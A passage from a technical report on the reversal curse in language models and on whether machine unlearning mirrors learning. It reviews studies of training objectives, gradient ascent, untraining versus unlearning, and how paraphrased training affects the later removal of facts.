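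### Why training strengthens only one direction

The most common explanation is the training objective. A model trained left to right on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is trained to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description, because the name comes first.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with GLM, a family of models that can train either by ordinary next-token prediction or by filling in a blanked-out stretch of text using the words on both sides. They fine-tuned GLM on Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities. With blank-filling, the 2-billion-weight version answered 88% of the reversed prompts correctly and the 10-billion-weight version 74%. With next-token prediction, both scored zero. Since the same pretrained models succeeded or failed depending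 on the training objective, the objective is part of the cause, though Lv and colleagues call it one of many potential factors.

They then adapted the idea to Llama, which normally attends only to earlier tokens. During fine-tuning, each token could attend to both earlier and later tokens. The model treated each later token as if it were the same distance before the current one, so it encountered no unfamiliar distances. At test time, the model again attended only to earlier tokens. Its accuracy on reversed prompts rose by about 70 points.

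Allen-Zhu and Li's BERT-style model was poor even at ordinary questions because its training hid single words, which a model can often predict from their neighbours. GLM hides a whole stretch of text at once, which removes much of that clue. The BERT-style result therefore doesn't show, as Allen-Zhu and Li argued, that models which process text in both directions can't solve the problem.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out what next-token training does to the weights. Their simplest model reads one token and predicts the next. In the easiest case its weights form a table Θ with a row for each token it can read and a column for each token it can predict. The probability of token y after token x is

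$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\Theta_{xy}}}{\sum_{v} e^{\Theta_{xv}}}.$$

This formula uses only row x. If the model trains on the pair "x, then y" with learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes each entry in that row by

$$\Delta\Theta_{xv} = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - p(v \mid x)\big),$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The entry for y goes up and every other entry in row x goes down. The reverse question asks for the probability of x after y, which depends on row y, and training has not touched that row.

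In real models, tokens share weights instead of each having a separate row. Zhu and colleagues proved that the result still holds approximately when the tokens have random vectors of sufficiently high dimension, even if the model sees many other pairs in both orders. For a one-layer transformer that starts with all the relevant weights at zero, they showed that the probability of the trained direction approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse never exceeds 1/M for a vocabulary of M tokens. They also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. It learned its training data nearly perfectly but did no better than guessing on the untrained directions of the 60 pairs.

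The same method explains some of the difficulty with birth months. Zhu and colleagues proved that a one-layer model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate texts does not learn from them to go directly from A to C. "Anya was born in October" and "October is an even month" are two such statements, and the model can combine them by writing "October" before it answers.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the update but still changes only row x of the table. In this simplified model, if training had covered both orders, unlearning the sentence in one order would therefore leave the other intact. The proof does not guarantee the same result in a large model, whose weights are shared among many tokens and facts.

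### One stored fact or two

If training on blank-filling makes a model answer in both directions, the model might have stored the fact once in a form it can use either way, or it might have stored the fact twice. This matters for removal because deleting one of two copies leaves the other.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to tell these apart using four sets of invented facts. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, but the test facts appeared only forwards. They compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide some of the words. The first is the standard training for BERT-style models. The second, for models that read from left to right, shows a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out and then the complete sentence, so the model sees the description before it has to predict the name. Reverse accuracy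 was near 0% with next-token training and varied with the data for the other two methods, as the table shows for three of the four sets.

| Invented facts | BERT-style training | Blanked copy, then full sentence | Either method, but never predicting the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols, models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
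| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column gives the results when Coda-Forno and colleagues kept everything else the same but never blanked out "the name", which here means whatever comes first in the forward sentence. The model never had to predict the name from the rest, and reverse accuracy fell to zero on every set. Reading in both directions is therefore not enough by itself, and the model needs practice at producing the first item from the second.

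Coda-Forno and colleagues then recorded the models' activations at the point where they answer forward and reverse prompts for 20 facts. The activations for the two directions were far apart, in some cases as far apart as those for unrelated facts. They also looked for a consistent difference between a fact and its reverse, which a model could use as a general rule for turning facts around, but a linear classifier could not recognize one. In models trained with blanked copies, it could not tell a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts, and in BERT-style models, it mostly confused them with two different facts about the same subject. They conclude that both training methods lead models to store the two directions as separate entries.

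These measurements support that conclusion but don't prove it. The answer to the forward prompt is the description and the answer to the reverse prompt is the name, so the activations just before the answer would probably differ even if both prompts drew on a single stored fact. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier could detect only linear patterns. They are also inconsistent about which models group entries more strongly by subject, naming the models trained with blanked copies when they describe the distances but the BERT-style models in their conclusion. The experiment in which the models never predicted the name is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect, although it shows that the reverse needs its own practice, not how the model stores the result.

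Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks in any order instead of from left to right, suffer much less from the reversal curse, so training them on one order does help with the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that blank-filling alone does not explain this. Training on "Power is Knowledge" with the first word blanked out teaches the model to recover "Power" from a "Knowledge" to its right. The reverse question, "Knowledge is" followed by a blank, puts "Knowledge" on the left, and the model was never trained to recover "Power" from that position.

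Jeon and colleagues argue that a transformer stores how strongly "Knowledge" suggests "Power" separately from the two words' positions. A word's position affects only how much attention the model pays to it, at least in models that encode the distance between words instead of each word's absolute position. Training on one order therefore strengthens an association that the model can also use in the other. A one-layer diffusion model trained on ten-token sequences in one order was 99.3% accurate in that order and 43.1% accurate in reverse, while a comparable next-token model got 99.8% and 0.0%. When they changed how the diffusion model encodes position, its reverse accuracy ranged from 11.5% with absolute positions to 99.8% with a scheme that only adds a penalty or bonus for distance. They saw the same tendencies in LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model. As it learned facts about parents and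 their children in one order, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer.

This fits the idea of two entries. Jeon and colleagues describe the association from "Knowledge" to "Power". The association from "Power" to "Knowledge" is a separate entry in the same table, which the model learns when "Knowledge" is the masked word. A masked diffusion model learns both associations from a single sentence, whereas a next-token model learns only one. On this account, an unlearning method would have to remove both associations even from a model without the reversal curse.

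### Where recent models stand

The 2026 studies find that ordinary next-token training still produces the reversal curse in newer models, at least small ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues got reverse accuracy near zero with the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma-3. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got the same result when they taught 100 invented marriages in one direction to the 1-billion-weight version of Llama-3.2.

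Ma and colleagues also found a partial remedy that doesn't require stating the facts in reverse. To the forward fact "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" they added two statements that carry no new information, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and who the wife of "Alice's husband" is. It then correctly named Bob's wife about half the time, up from near zero with the forward fact alone.

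They explain this with a one-layer transformer, in which gradient descent tends towards the simplest weights that fit the training data. When the data contain only forward facts, those weights give every candidate wife the same score. Adding the uninformative statements gives the right wife the highest score. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", which real models can only approximate.

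The remedy is also fragile. The more obvious statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, and it led the model to answer that the wife of Bob is Bob about 60% of the time. The successful recipe's accuracy was nearly 100% for names that were a single number but about 10% for names three tokens long, and real names are often longer. The recipe still made the model produce "Alice" in answer to a question about a wife. This is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model has to be trained to predict the first item, but it shows that the prompt need not include the second item during that training.

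None of these studies tests the largest commercial models of 2025 or 2026. Allen-Zhu and Li last checked GPT-4 and Llama-3 in May 2024, when both still failed their examples of reverse search and simple comparison. The problem may be less visible in larger models, because their training data contain well-known facts in many orders and they can write out intermediate steps before answering. Berglund and colleagues expect it to persist for rarely mentioned people and things, which are less likely to appear in both orders. Many people who ask for their data to be erased are probably rarely mentioned. A model may be able to recall a fact about them in only one direction, so removing it in that direction may be enough.

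## What it would mean for learning and unlearning to be symmetric

In the simple case where a model can recall a fact in only one direction, removing the fact can mirror learning it. Whether it does in harder cases depends on which of three claims "symmetry" refers to, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

### Three claims

| Name | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reach | An update on one text moves other prompt forms equally far in learning and in unlearning | If training on Anya's biography makes "Princeton" slightly more likely after the plain question, unlearning the biography makes it less likely by the same amount |
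| Full closure | Removal closes every prompt form that learning opened | After removal the model fails on the completion and on both birth-city questions, and also on the reverse question if it could answer that before |
| Equal variety | Removal needs as much variety of data as extraction did | If the model needed five varied biographies of Anya before it could answer questions about her, the forget set also needs about five |

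Equal reach is about the side effects of an update, full closure is about what the model can still do at the end, and equal variety is about the data someone has to collect before starting. The case for symmetry is strongest for equal reach, which follows from the mathematics of a single training step.

### One step in each direction

Let $L_x$ be the loss on a text x and $L_q$ the loss on the correct answer to a prompt q. The gradient $g_x$ is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which $L_x$ rises as that weight increases. A descent step of size η on x changes the weights from θ to $\theta - \eta g_x$. If the step is small, the loss on q changes almost in proportion to it:

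$$L_q(\theta - \eta g_x) - L_q(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_x, g_q\rangle .$$

The angle brackets are an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. An ascent step on x moves the weights the other way:

$$L_q(\theta + \eta g_x) - L_q(\theta) \approx +\eta\,\langle g_x, g_q\rangle .$$

For one small step from the same weights, learning and unlearning a fact have equal reach because they change the loss on another statement by equal amounts in opposite directions. The inner product of the two losses' gradients is large when the same changes to the weights lower both losses. It is zero when the losses depend on different weights, as they do for a fact and its reverse in Zhu and colleagues' simplest model.

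The approximation is good for language models. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared a gradient-based estimate of this kind with the exact effect of one step at many points during fine-tuning on preferences and rewards. The squared correlation was close to 1.

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the inner product to study whether forgetting some facts about a person spreads to other facts about them. Their model had memorized ten question-answer pairs about each of 20 TOFU authors, and they ran gradient ascent on five of each author's ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the right answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 on the requested pairs and from 0.996 to 0.624 on the omitted ones. It had also fallen to 0.658 for authors outside the request, so nearly all the loss on the omitted pairs was general damage.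 The inner products supported the same conclusion, since the effect on the omitted pairs stayed near zero once Kim and colleagues subtracted the effect on other authors.

Different facts about one author probably overlap less than different ways of asking for one fact, so this experiment does not test equal reach. Kim and colleagues also treat the formula as a single-step diagnostic and recompute it at every step.

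A decomposition by Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, helps to show what can change between one step and the next. It splits the effect of training on x into three factors:

- how far the model's current prediction on x is from the correct answer
- how similarly the model's outputs on x and q depend on the weights
- how a change in the raw scores after q translates into a change in probability

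*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity factor stayed fairly stable while a model trained on images of handwritten digits, whereas the error on x changed steadily. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during language-model fine-tuning. If so, equal reach may hold roughly over many steps, provided that we measure q's movement relative to x's.

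### A toy example with two prompts

The following example is this report's own. A model chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. It gives each prompt the score $s = w \cdot \varphi$, where w is the weight vector and φ is a fixed unit vector that describes the prompt. The probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.98 at a score of 4. The prompts x and q ask for the same fact, and c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

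Every step on x moves the weights along the vector for x, so the score of q changes by c times the change in the score of x, whether the step is descent or ascent. In this model, equal reach holds exactly for any number of steps.

If all weights start at zero and we train on x alone until x scores 4, the prompt q scores 4c. Running ascent on x until its score is back at 0 also returns q's score to 0. Full closure holds because everything the model could do with q came from training on x.

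Suppose we now train on both prompts until each scores 4, and again run ascent on x alone until it scores 0. The score of x falls by 4, so the score of q falls by 4c, to 4(1 − c).

| Cosine c | q after training on x alone | q after training on both and removing x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 (probability 0.60) | 3.6 (probability 0.97) |
| 0.5 | 2 (probability 0.88) | 2 (probability 0.88) |
| 0.9 | 3.6 (probability 0.97) | 0.4 (probability 0.60) |

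Knowledge augmentation can therefore have opposite effects on unlearning. If the cosine stays at 0.1, adding q to the training data lets the model recall the fact from q, and removing x barely weakens that recall. But a real network also learns how to represent its prompts, and varied training text may make those representations more alike. If augmentation raised the cosine from 0.1 to 0.9, removing x would also remove most of the recall from q.

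The toy example cannot show which effect is larger, because its vectors are fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest that overlap grows, since their models trained on augmented data retrieved every attribute from the person's name alone. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* found that learning from paraphrased descriptions improved later unlearning, which fits the same explanation.

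Ascent on x alone could also bring q to 0, but the score of x would have to fall by 4/c, which is 8 for a cosine of 0.5 and 40 for a cosine of 0.1. In the second case, a prompt about something else with a cosine of 0.1 to x would lose 4 points. Running ascent on x and q together until both reach 0 would lower that prompt's score by about 0.7 points, even if it also had a cosine of 0.1 to q. A broader forget set can therefore do less damage to other prompts than a narrow one whose scores are pushed further down.

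Equal reach can hold while the other two claims fail. Suppose that two wordings of a fact have a cosine of 0 to each other and a question has a cosine of 0.5 to both. A prompt counts as answered if the right answer has a probability above 0.95. Training on one wording to a score of 4 raises the question's score to 2, which is too low to count as answered. Training on both wordings raises it to 4, which is enough. Ascent on one wording then returns the question's score to 2, so it no longer counts as answered. Equal variety fails because the model needed training on two wordings to answer the question, but ascent on only one to stop answering it. Full closure fails because the other wording still scores 4.

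Full closure can hold on its own when gradient ascent destroys the model. A model that produces only gibberish can't answer any question about Anya, even if the forget set contained only one sentence. But its accuracy on other questions has fallen much more than learning that sentence raised it, and removing the fact required less varied text than making it extractable did.

Equal variety can hold while the other two claims fail. Suppose a model needed five wordings of a fact before it could answer ordinary questions about Anya, and removing those answers also takes five. Equal reach fails if each ascent step changes the answers to unseen questions half as much as a training step did, though a longer run can make up the difference. Full closure fails if the training data also stated the fact in reverse and the forget set did not, because the model can still answer the reverse question. Experimenters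 therefore have to test the claims separately, by varying the phrasing in training for equal variety and by comparing answers to the same prompts before and after removal for the other two.

### What breaks the symmetry over a full run

Gradient ascent exactly undoes training in the special case where a model trains on a single text in vanishingly small steps. Ascent on that text then takes the model back along the same path, because the ascent direction is the opposite of the descent direction at every point. Actual training takes larger steps and involves other texts.

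Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked out how much this matters by writing the final weights as the initial weights plus two sums. The first sum adds up the gradients that every batch would have had at the initial weights. Its order does not matter, so a developer can cancel a text's contribution by adding its gradients back. The second sum contains the curvature terms, which describe how each step altered the gradients of later steps. It does depend on the order, and the size of its main part is at most about

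$$\eta^2\,\sigma\,\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert\,\frac{t-1}{2},$$

where t is the number of steps, σ measures the curvature of the loss and $\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert$ is the distance the weights have travelled. The bound is zero only if training took a single step or the loss has no curvature. In their image classifiers, an estimate based on this formula grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. Correcting for the curvature terms that involve one example would cost at least as much as the original training if each batch held a single example.

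Gradient ascent usually differs from the cancellation that Thudi and colleagues propose because it computes its gradient at the final weights, when the model has already fitted the text closely. Their method adds back a gradient computed at the initial weights, before the model had learned the text.

Training takes large steps when it starts to learn a fact and tiny ones by the end, so gradient ascent on the trained model starts with tiny steps. This happens because the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If "Princeton" starts at a probability of 0.001, the gradient has size 0.999. Once training has raised the probability to 0.99, the gradient has size 0.01.

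In the toy example, let training time be the step size times the number of steps, with the steps very small. Ascent on x alone takes about 49 units to lower its score from 4 to 2, 8 more to reach 0, and 5 more to reach −4. A developer who watches only the first part of the run may conclude that the method isn't working, raise the step size, and overshoot.

Learning slows down as the probability p of the right token approaches 1, but gradient ascent doesn't slow down when p falls to the level of a model that never saw the fact. Once the model no longer predicts the fact, 1 − p is close to 1, so the push stays at full strength. Zhang and colleagues showed that in a simple classifier, each further step can then move the output by a constant amount, so the model diverges in proportion to the number of steps. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the loss can keep rising either because the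 score for the right token falls or because the scores for wrong tokens rise.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, attribute the damage from gradient ascent to a different factor. They write the gradient as 1/p times the gradient of the probability p, and argue that 1/p puts ever more weight on tokens the model has already forgotten. This overstates the effect, because the gradient of p contains a factor of p that cancels the 1/p, leaving a gradient that doesn't fade as p falls. Still, when they ran gradient ascent on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the estimated harm to the retained data followed the estimated effect on the forget set in both timing and scale.

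The retain loss that most methods add also pulls the model away from an exact reversal. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu et al., 2026) tested 14 unlearning methods on TOFU with three sizes of Llama-3. After unlearning, it measured the difference in log-probability between the right token and its strongest competitor at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations, this difference was higher than in the retain-only model. In the remaining one it was lower, but the model had lost its general abilities.

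For preference-style losses such as NPO, Yin and colleagues' explanation is that the retain loss keeps supporting wording shared by the forget and retain sets after the forget loss has weakened. About 44% of the word pairs in the forget set also appeared in the retain set. For several other methods, they assume rather than derive that the retain loss sets such a floor, though they measured the floor directly in 34 of the 42 combinations.

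The retain loss can also move a model in the opposite direction from retraining. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Ascent Fails to Forget* for a simple classifier that combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set. Suppose the forget set is a tenth the size of the retain set, and a feature is half as common in the forget set as in the retain set. Deleting the forget set makes the feature slightly more common in the training data, so retraining gives it slightly more weight. Ascent gives it less weight because some forget examples have the feature.

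In their formula, the relative number that sets the feature's weight is about 0.95 for the original model, 1 for the retrained one and 0.5 for the combined method. Leaving the original model unchanged would therefore have been closer to retraining than applying the combined method. The result depends on the overlap between the two sets. An invented person whose details appear nowhere else would be affected less than a real person who shares an employer or a home town with many others.

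Sometimes the retrained model has features that the original never had, so removing features from the original cannot produce it. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, built a classification problem with an easy shortcut and a harder signal. The shortcut predicts the label throughout the data. The harder signal predicts it correctly in the retain set and wrongly in the forget set, and they scaled the data so that the two cancel. A model trained on all the data therefore learns only the shortcut, while a model trained on the retain set alone learns the harder signal and relies on it almost entirely, even if the forget set was a tiny fraction of the data.

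Gradient ascent eventually reached the same balance between the two signals, but in some conditions it took nearly as long as retraining from scratch. Training on random labels for the forget set never reached that balance. A model probably doesn't need to learn anything new to lose Anya's biography. The result matters more for widely stated facts, whose texts also shape how the model handles other subjects.

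A strict reversal of learning would also remove abilities in the opposite order from the one in which they were learned. In Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training, the model memorized the biographies of the held-out people first and only later began to answer questions about them, so the answers should disappear first and the memorized text last. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, moved a model's weights in a straight line from their original to their unlearned values and tested the model along the way on the MUSE benchmark. Memorization of the text disappeared first, and deeper forgetting came later. A straight line is not the path the weights took during unlearning, so this is only a hint that unlearning runs in a different order.

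### Some prompts or every prompt

Even without these complications, removal would be harder than extraction, because people judge them by different standards. Experimenters test extraction by trying a number of prompts and reporting how many work, so Allen-Zhu and Li's 96.6% is a clear success. But a removal that blocked 96.6% of the prompt forms would leave the fact available to anyone who tried the rest.

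*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) adopts the strict standard. In its example of a person's employer, a deletion succeeds only if no applicable prompt brings the employer back. Those prompts include the direct question, paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank sentences, questions about related facts, requests for a list or summary, and questions that reverse the relation.

The strict standard gets harder to meet as the number of prompt forms grows. Suppose a method blocks each of 20 forms with probability 0.95. It blocks 19 on average, but if the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 36% chance of blocking all 20. Prompt forms overlap, so a method that blocks one will often block similar ones, and the true chance is probably higher. But someone trying to recover the fact needs only one of the 20 to work, so the average is a poor guide to whether they will succeed.

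A single prompt can show that a fact is still available, if it elicits the fact reliably and more often than it would from a retain-only model. Because another wording may still work, the failure of a hundred prompts doesn't establish that the fact is gone.

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), some unlearned models matched the retrained reference adequately on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. But on paraphrases used in neither, their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 lower than the never-learned level, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise found that unlearning scientific claims carried over poorly to differently phrased questions.

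Learning and unlearning have to be measured by the same standard before these results can show that unlearning is narrower, as is often claimed. If training on one text lets a model state a fact in response to four of ten prompt forms, and unlearning that text stops it from doing so for the same four, learning and unlearning have equal reach. Yet an experimenter testing extraction would say that the model had partly learned the fact, while someone checking for removal would say that the removal had failed if the model had learned to answer the other six forms from other texts.

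### The influence of a text or the knowledge in it

Whether those other six forms need closing depends on the purpose of the removal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different problems. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of the particular texts in the forget set, and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything those texts exemplify, including examples outside the set.

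Each problem has its own reference model. If D is the training data, S the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the examples in D of the fact or behaviour to be removed, then

- untraining should produce a model like one trained on D without S
- unlearning should produce a model like one trained on D without $S^{\text{full}}$

A retain-only model is trained on all the data except the forget set. If the forget set contains every example relevant to a fact, this is the same as a model that never saw the fact. Most experiments with fictitious authors meet this condition.

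Untraining and unlearning can require very different coverage for the same forget set. If the training data contain a single biography of Anya and the forget set is that biography, both require that the model no longer give her facts under any prompt form. If the data contain five varied biographies and the forget set has one of them, a model retrained on the other four would probably still answer most questions about her. Unlearning still requires full coverage in that case, but untraining requires almost none, and a method that made the model unable to name her birth city would remove more than untraining calls for.

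If the forget set contains four of a person's five biographies, a model retrained without them sees only the fifth. Judging by the models that saw one biography per person, it might complete that text perfectly and still fail nearly all questions about the person. Untraining would then have to make the original model fail those questions while keeping its ability to complete the fifth biography. The celebrity experiment suggests an exception for models that also saw varied biographies of many other people.

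Triantafillou and colleagues use two measures from earlier work to describe the effect of leaving a text out of training. A text's self-influence is how much more often the model predicts that text correctly when it was in the training data. Its cross-influence on another example is how much more often the model predicts that example correctly when the text was in the training data. Cross-influence is close to what reach measures here, but it compares two complete training runs, whereas the inner product estimates the effect of a single step. Untraining a text with low influence of both kinds should leave the model as it is. If the text has high self-influence and low cross-influence, only predictions on the text itself should get worse.

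They also compare untraining with training and unlearning with learning. Training lowers the loss on a particular set of examples, and learning means doing better on examples outside it. A model that memorizes a biography but can't answer questions about it has been trained without learning much. Similarly, gradient ascent can stop a model from completing the biography while leaving it able to answer the questions, which is untraining without unlearning. Narrow removal therefore looks less like a defect peculiar to unlearning algorithms, since ordinary training on a single text also tends to produce narrow results.

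The comparison also affects which tests are appropriate. A membership inference attack estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. A model can pass this test for one of Anya's biographies and still give her birth city because it was trained on the others, so the test suits untraining but is a poor measure of unlearning. Using the wrong method is also risky. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues on removing corrupted training data. In that work, algorithms that succeeded when the forget set held all the corrupted examples failed badly when it held only some.

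They class privacy requests as untraining, because the user asks for the deletion of specific data. That fits someone who wants their own posts removed, but not someone who wants a model to stop giving out their home address, since the address may also appear in texts that other people wrote. Both requests are about privacy, but only the second requires the model to withhold the information however it is prompted.

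The definition of unlearning is also limited because it needs a set of examples whose removal would have prevented the model from learning the fact, and Triantafillou and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to identify this set. For a birth city, it may include texts that only imply the answer, such as an article about a school in Princeton that lists Anya among its pupils. They leave open how large a forget set must be, relative to the full set, for unlearning to succeed, and suggest that this depends on the algorithm and on how representative the chosen texts are.

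## How varied phrasing and repetition in training change later removal

The equal-variety claim suggests that a fact's wording needs to vary as much in the forget set as it did in training, so a single wording is enough for a fact learned from only one.

Two studies from 2025 varied the training text before trying to remove facts from a model, and their results seem to conflict. In one, facts learned from three paraphrases were slightly easier to remove than facts learned from a single description. In the other, facts that appeared ten times as often in training, in varied wordings, were harder to remove.

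### One description or three

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained model on a single description of each fact and another copy on three paraphrases of each fact. They used two sets of invented facts. One is TOFU, and the other has 862 facts about the families, birthplaces and jobs of 100 fictitious people, for example that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father. They trained Llama-2 (7 billion weights), Llama-3 (8 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) on the 862 facts, but only Llama-2 on TOFU.

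They then tried to remove either 100 randomly chosen family facts or the 40 TOFU pairs about two of the authors. The forget set contained the exact fine-tuning texts, one new wording of each fact, or three new wordings. For each forget set, they ran both gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction, and saved a series of models as the removal got stronger.

They tested every saved model on wordings that appeared in neither the fine-tuning data nor the forget set. For a family fact, the score is the probability of the last key word in the sentence, given everything before it. For TOFU, it is the probability of the reference answer, given the question.

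Before any removal, Llama-2 scored 0.47 on unseen wordings of the family facts when it had learned each fact from one description, and 0.68 when it had learned each from three. The other two models showed similar gaps. This matches what Allen-Zhu and Li found about variety, but 0.47 from a single description is far better than their single-biography models scored. Short sentences probably help because they put the name right next to the attribute. The test is also easier because the last key word is sometimes the relation. For example, the prompt "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his" includes both names, so only "father" is left to predict, and a model that had not been trained on the Perrys might well guess it.

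### Two ways to score a trade-off

Each series of saved models gives a curve. The horizontal axis shows the average score on the facts to remove, and the vertical axis shows the average score on the facts to keep. A good method moves left quickly and down slowly. Wu and colleagues summarize each curve with two numbers:

- Norm-AUC divides every score by its value before removal, so that all curves start at (1, 1), and takes the area under the curve. A value of 0.5 means that the facts to remove and the facts to keep fade at the same rate, and 1 would mean perfectly selective removal.
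- AUC leaves the scores as they are, joins the start of the curve to the point (1, 1) with a straight line, and takes the area under the whole.

Wu and colleagues report that paraphrased training did as well as or better than single descriptions in 44 of 48 comparisons, made up of 24 pairs of experiments each scored by AUC and Norm-AUC. The scores in their table give 43. Paraphrased training did better on AUC in all 24 pairs, and as well or better on Norm-AUC in 19.

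The clean sweep in AUC says little about unlearning. Suppose that the facts to keep and the facts to remove start at the same score s, and that the curve has a Norm-AUC of N. The curve then fills part of a square with side s, which contributes s²N to the area, and the straight line from (s, s) to (1, 1) contributes (1 − s²)/2. Together they give

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + s^2\left(N - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

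For any N above 0.5, a model that starts with a higher score gets a higher AUC, even if its removal is no more selective. In one of the 24 pairs, Wu and colleagues subtracted a task vector built from one new wording, and Llama-2 had a Norm-AUC of 0.62 after either kind of training. With starting scores of 0.47 and 0.68, the formula gives AUCs of 0.53 and 0.56, close to the reported 0.53 and 0.57.

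The formula also explains why AUC is uninformative for TOFU. Llama-2 started at only 0.12 on unseen wordings after one description and 0.16 after three, so even perfect removal would barely lift AUC above 0.51. All twelve reported values are 0.50 or 0.51. The starting scores are low partly because the test requires the exact words of a full-sentence answer. A model might have learned that the author from Santiago is Jaime Vasquez and still give a low probability to one particular sentence saying so.

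### What the forget sets show

Norm-AUC is the fairer measure for comparing models that start at different levels. The table shows its average over the three models that Wu and colleagues trained on the family facts.

| Method | Forget set | Learned from one description | Learned from three paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Exact training texts | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | One new wording | 0.60 | 0.62 |
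| Gradient ascent | Three new wordings | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Task vector | Exact training texts | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Task vector | One new wording | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Task vector | Three new wordings | 0.68 | 0.68 |

For facts learned from a single description, that exact text was the worst forget set with both gradient ascent and task vectors, although it would have been the best if removal had to match learning. A likely reason is that the model already predicted those texts with a probability of about 0.95 or more, so gradient ascent started with tiny steps. A task vector comes from further training on the forget set, and a model that already predicts a text well has little left to learn from it. Both methods can change the model more when the wording is new.

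Varied forget sets helped, at least with task vectors, but they helped about as much with facts learned from one description as with facts learned from three. The rule implies that they should matter most for facts learned from varied text. Going from one new wording to three raised the task-vector score by about 0.06 in both cases. With gradient ascent, the gain was about 0.02 for facts learned from one description and 0.01 for facts learned from three.

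Most of the advantage of paraphrased training appears in the rows for exact texts, where the comparison is uneven because the forget set has three texts per fact for a model trained on three paraphrases and only one for a model trained on a single description. In the other rows, where both models had the same forget sets, paraphrased training improved Norm-AUC by only about 0.01 on average. The gain on TOFU was larger, at 0.04 to 0.06, but those facts were barely extractable to begin with. The safest conclusion is that learning a fact from three paraphrases made it no harder to remove selectively, and possibly a little easier.

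Removal can work much better on the texts a model memorized than on paraphrases of them. When Wu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the exact TOFU pairs that a model had learned from, Norm-AUC was 0.90 on those pairs and 0.65 on paraphrases. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, this is good untraining but mediocre unlearning.

*Recover-to-Forget* (2025) reports a stronger effect of variety in the forget set. Its method reconstructs the full model's gradient from small LoRA updates. As the number of paraphrases of each target rose from one to eight, forgetting increased almost steadily on all four benchmarks, and damage to other knowledge hardly changed. The gain was clearest on a celebrity trivia benchmark and on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, both of which test knowledge that models pick up in pretraining. It was smaller on MUSE, which the study attributes to the variety already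 present in that benchmark's texts. These experiments do not show how many wordings the models learned each fact from, so they support using varied forget sets but not the claim that the variety has to match that of the training data.

### How much training each fact received

The comparison between one description and three also changed the amount of training. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2 for five passes over the data in both conditions, so the model trained on paraphrases saw each fact 15 times and the other model saw it five times. With batches of 16 texts, that is about 810 steps against 270 on the family facts. Any difference between the two models could come from the extra training, the variety, or both. Training on the single descriptions for 15 passes would have separated these effects, although the longer run might also have made the model overfit those sentences.

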